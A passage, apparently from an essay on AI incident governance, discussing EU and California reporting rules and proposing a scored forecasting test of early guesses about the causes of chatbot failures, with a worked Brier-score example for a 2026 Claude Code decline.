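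Some governments now require reports, but only for serious cases. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act covers events such as deaths and serious property damage, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days. California requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the nine incidents would probably not have qualified.

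The European reporting process would suit a study of first guesses well, because a company's initial report names the likely cause and its final report gives the root cause. If regulators published both, anyone could check how often the two causes matched without searching for old posts. The main weakness would still be that the same company writes both reports.

### A fair test of early guesses

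An organiser could run a test now with a website and a fixed set of questions. As soon as a recognisable report of an incident appears, the site would ask five yes-or-no questions, each about whether a fault in a particular layer contributed. Participants would enter a probability for each, and the site would record the time and close after 24 hours. Separate questions are better than a single choice because causes can combine. Fixing the questions in advance also avoids a weakness of Pfau's Manifold market about Bing, where people could add explanations later.

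The organiser would have to announce beforehand what counts as the answer, such as the fullest account available after six months. Two people who could not see the participants' names would then score the guesses. Unexplained incidents would stay in the published total.

The next table applies this to the decline of Claude Code in 2026, where Anthropic found faults in both the serving software and the instructions. It compares an invented participant with someone who always uses rough starting rates.

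| Layer | Contributed? | Participant | Squared gap | Starting rates | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| Further training | No | 30% | 0.09 | 33% | 0.11 |
| Instructions | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 33% | 0.45 |
| Search results | No | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| Serving software | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 33% | 0.45 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.10 | | 0.20 |

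Guessing the starting rates requires no knowledge of the incident, yet it scores better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A participant should therefore get credit for skill only for doing better than the starting rates.

Mechanisms are harder to list in advance. Participants could describe one in a sentence, say what would prove it wrong and give a probability.

Researchers could also plant faults in their own chatbots rather than wait 25 years for enough incidents. They could add a bad instruction to one, train another with a flawed reward and corrupt the arithmetic in a third, then let outsiders examine the replies. The researchers would know each cause for certain, without relying on a company's account. However, planted faults might be simpler than real ones, and participants would know from the start that something was wrong.
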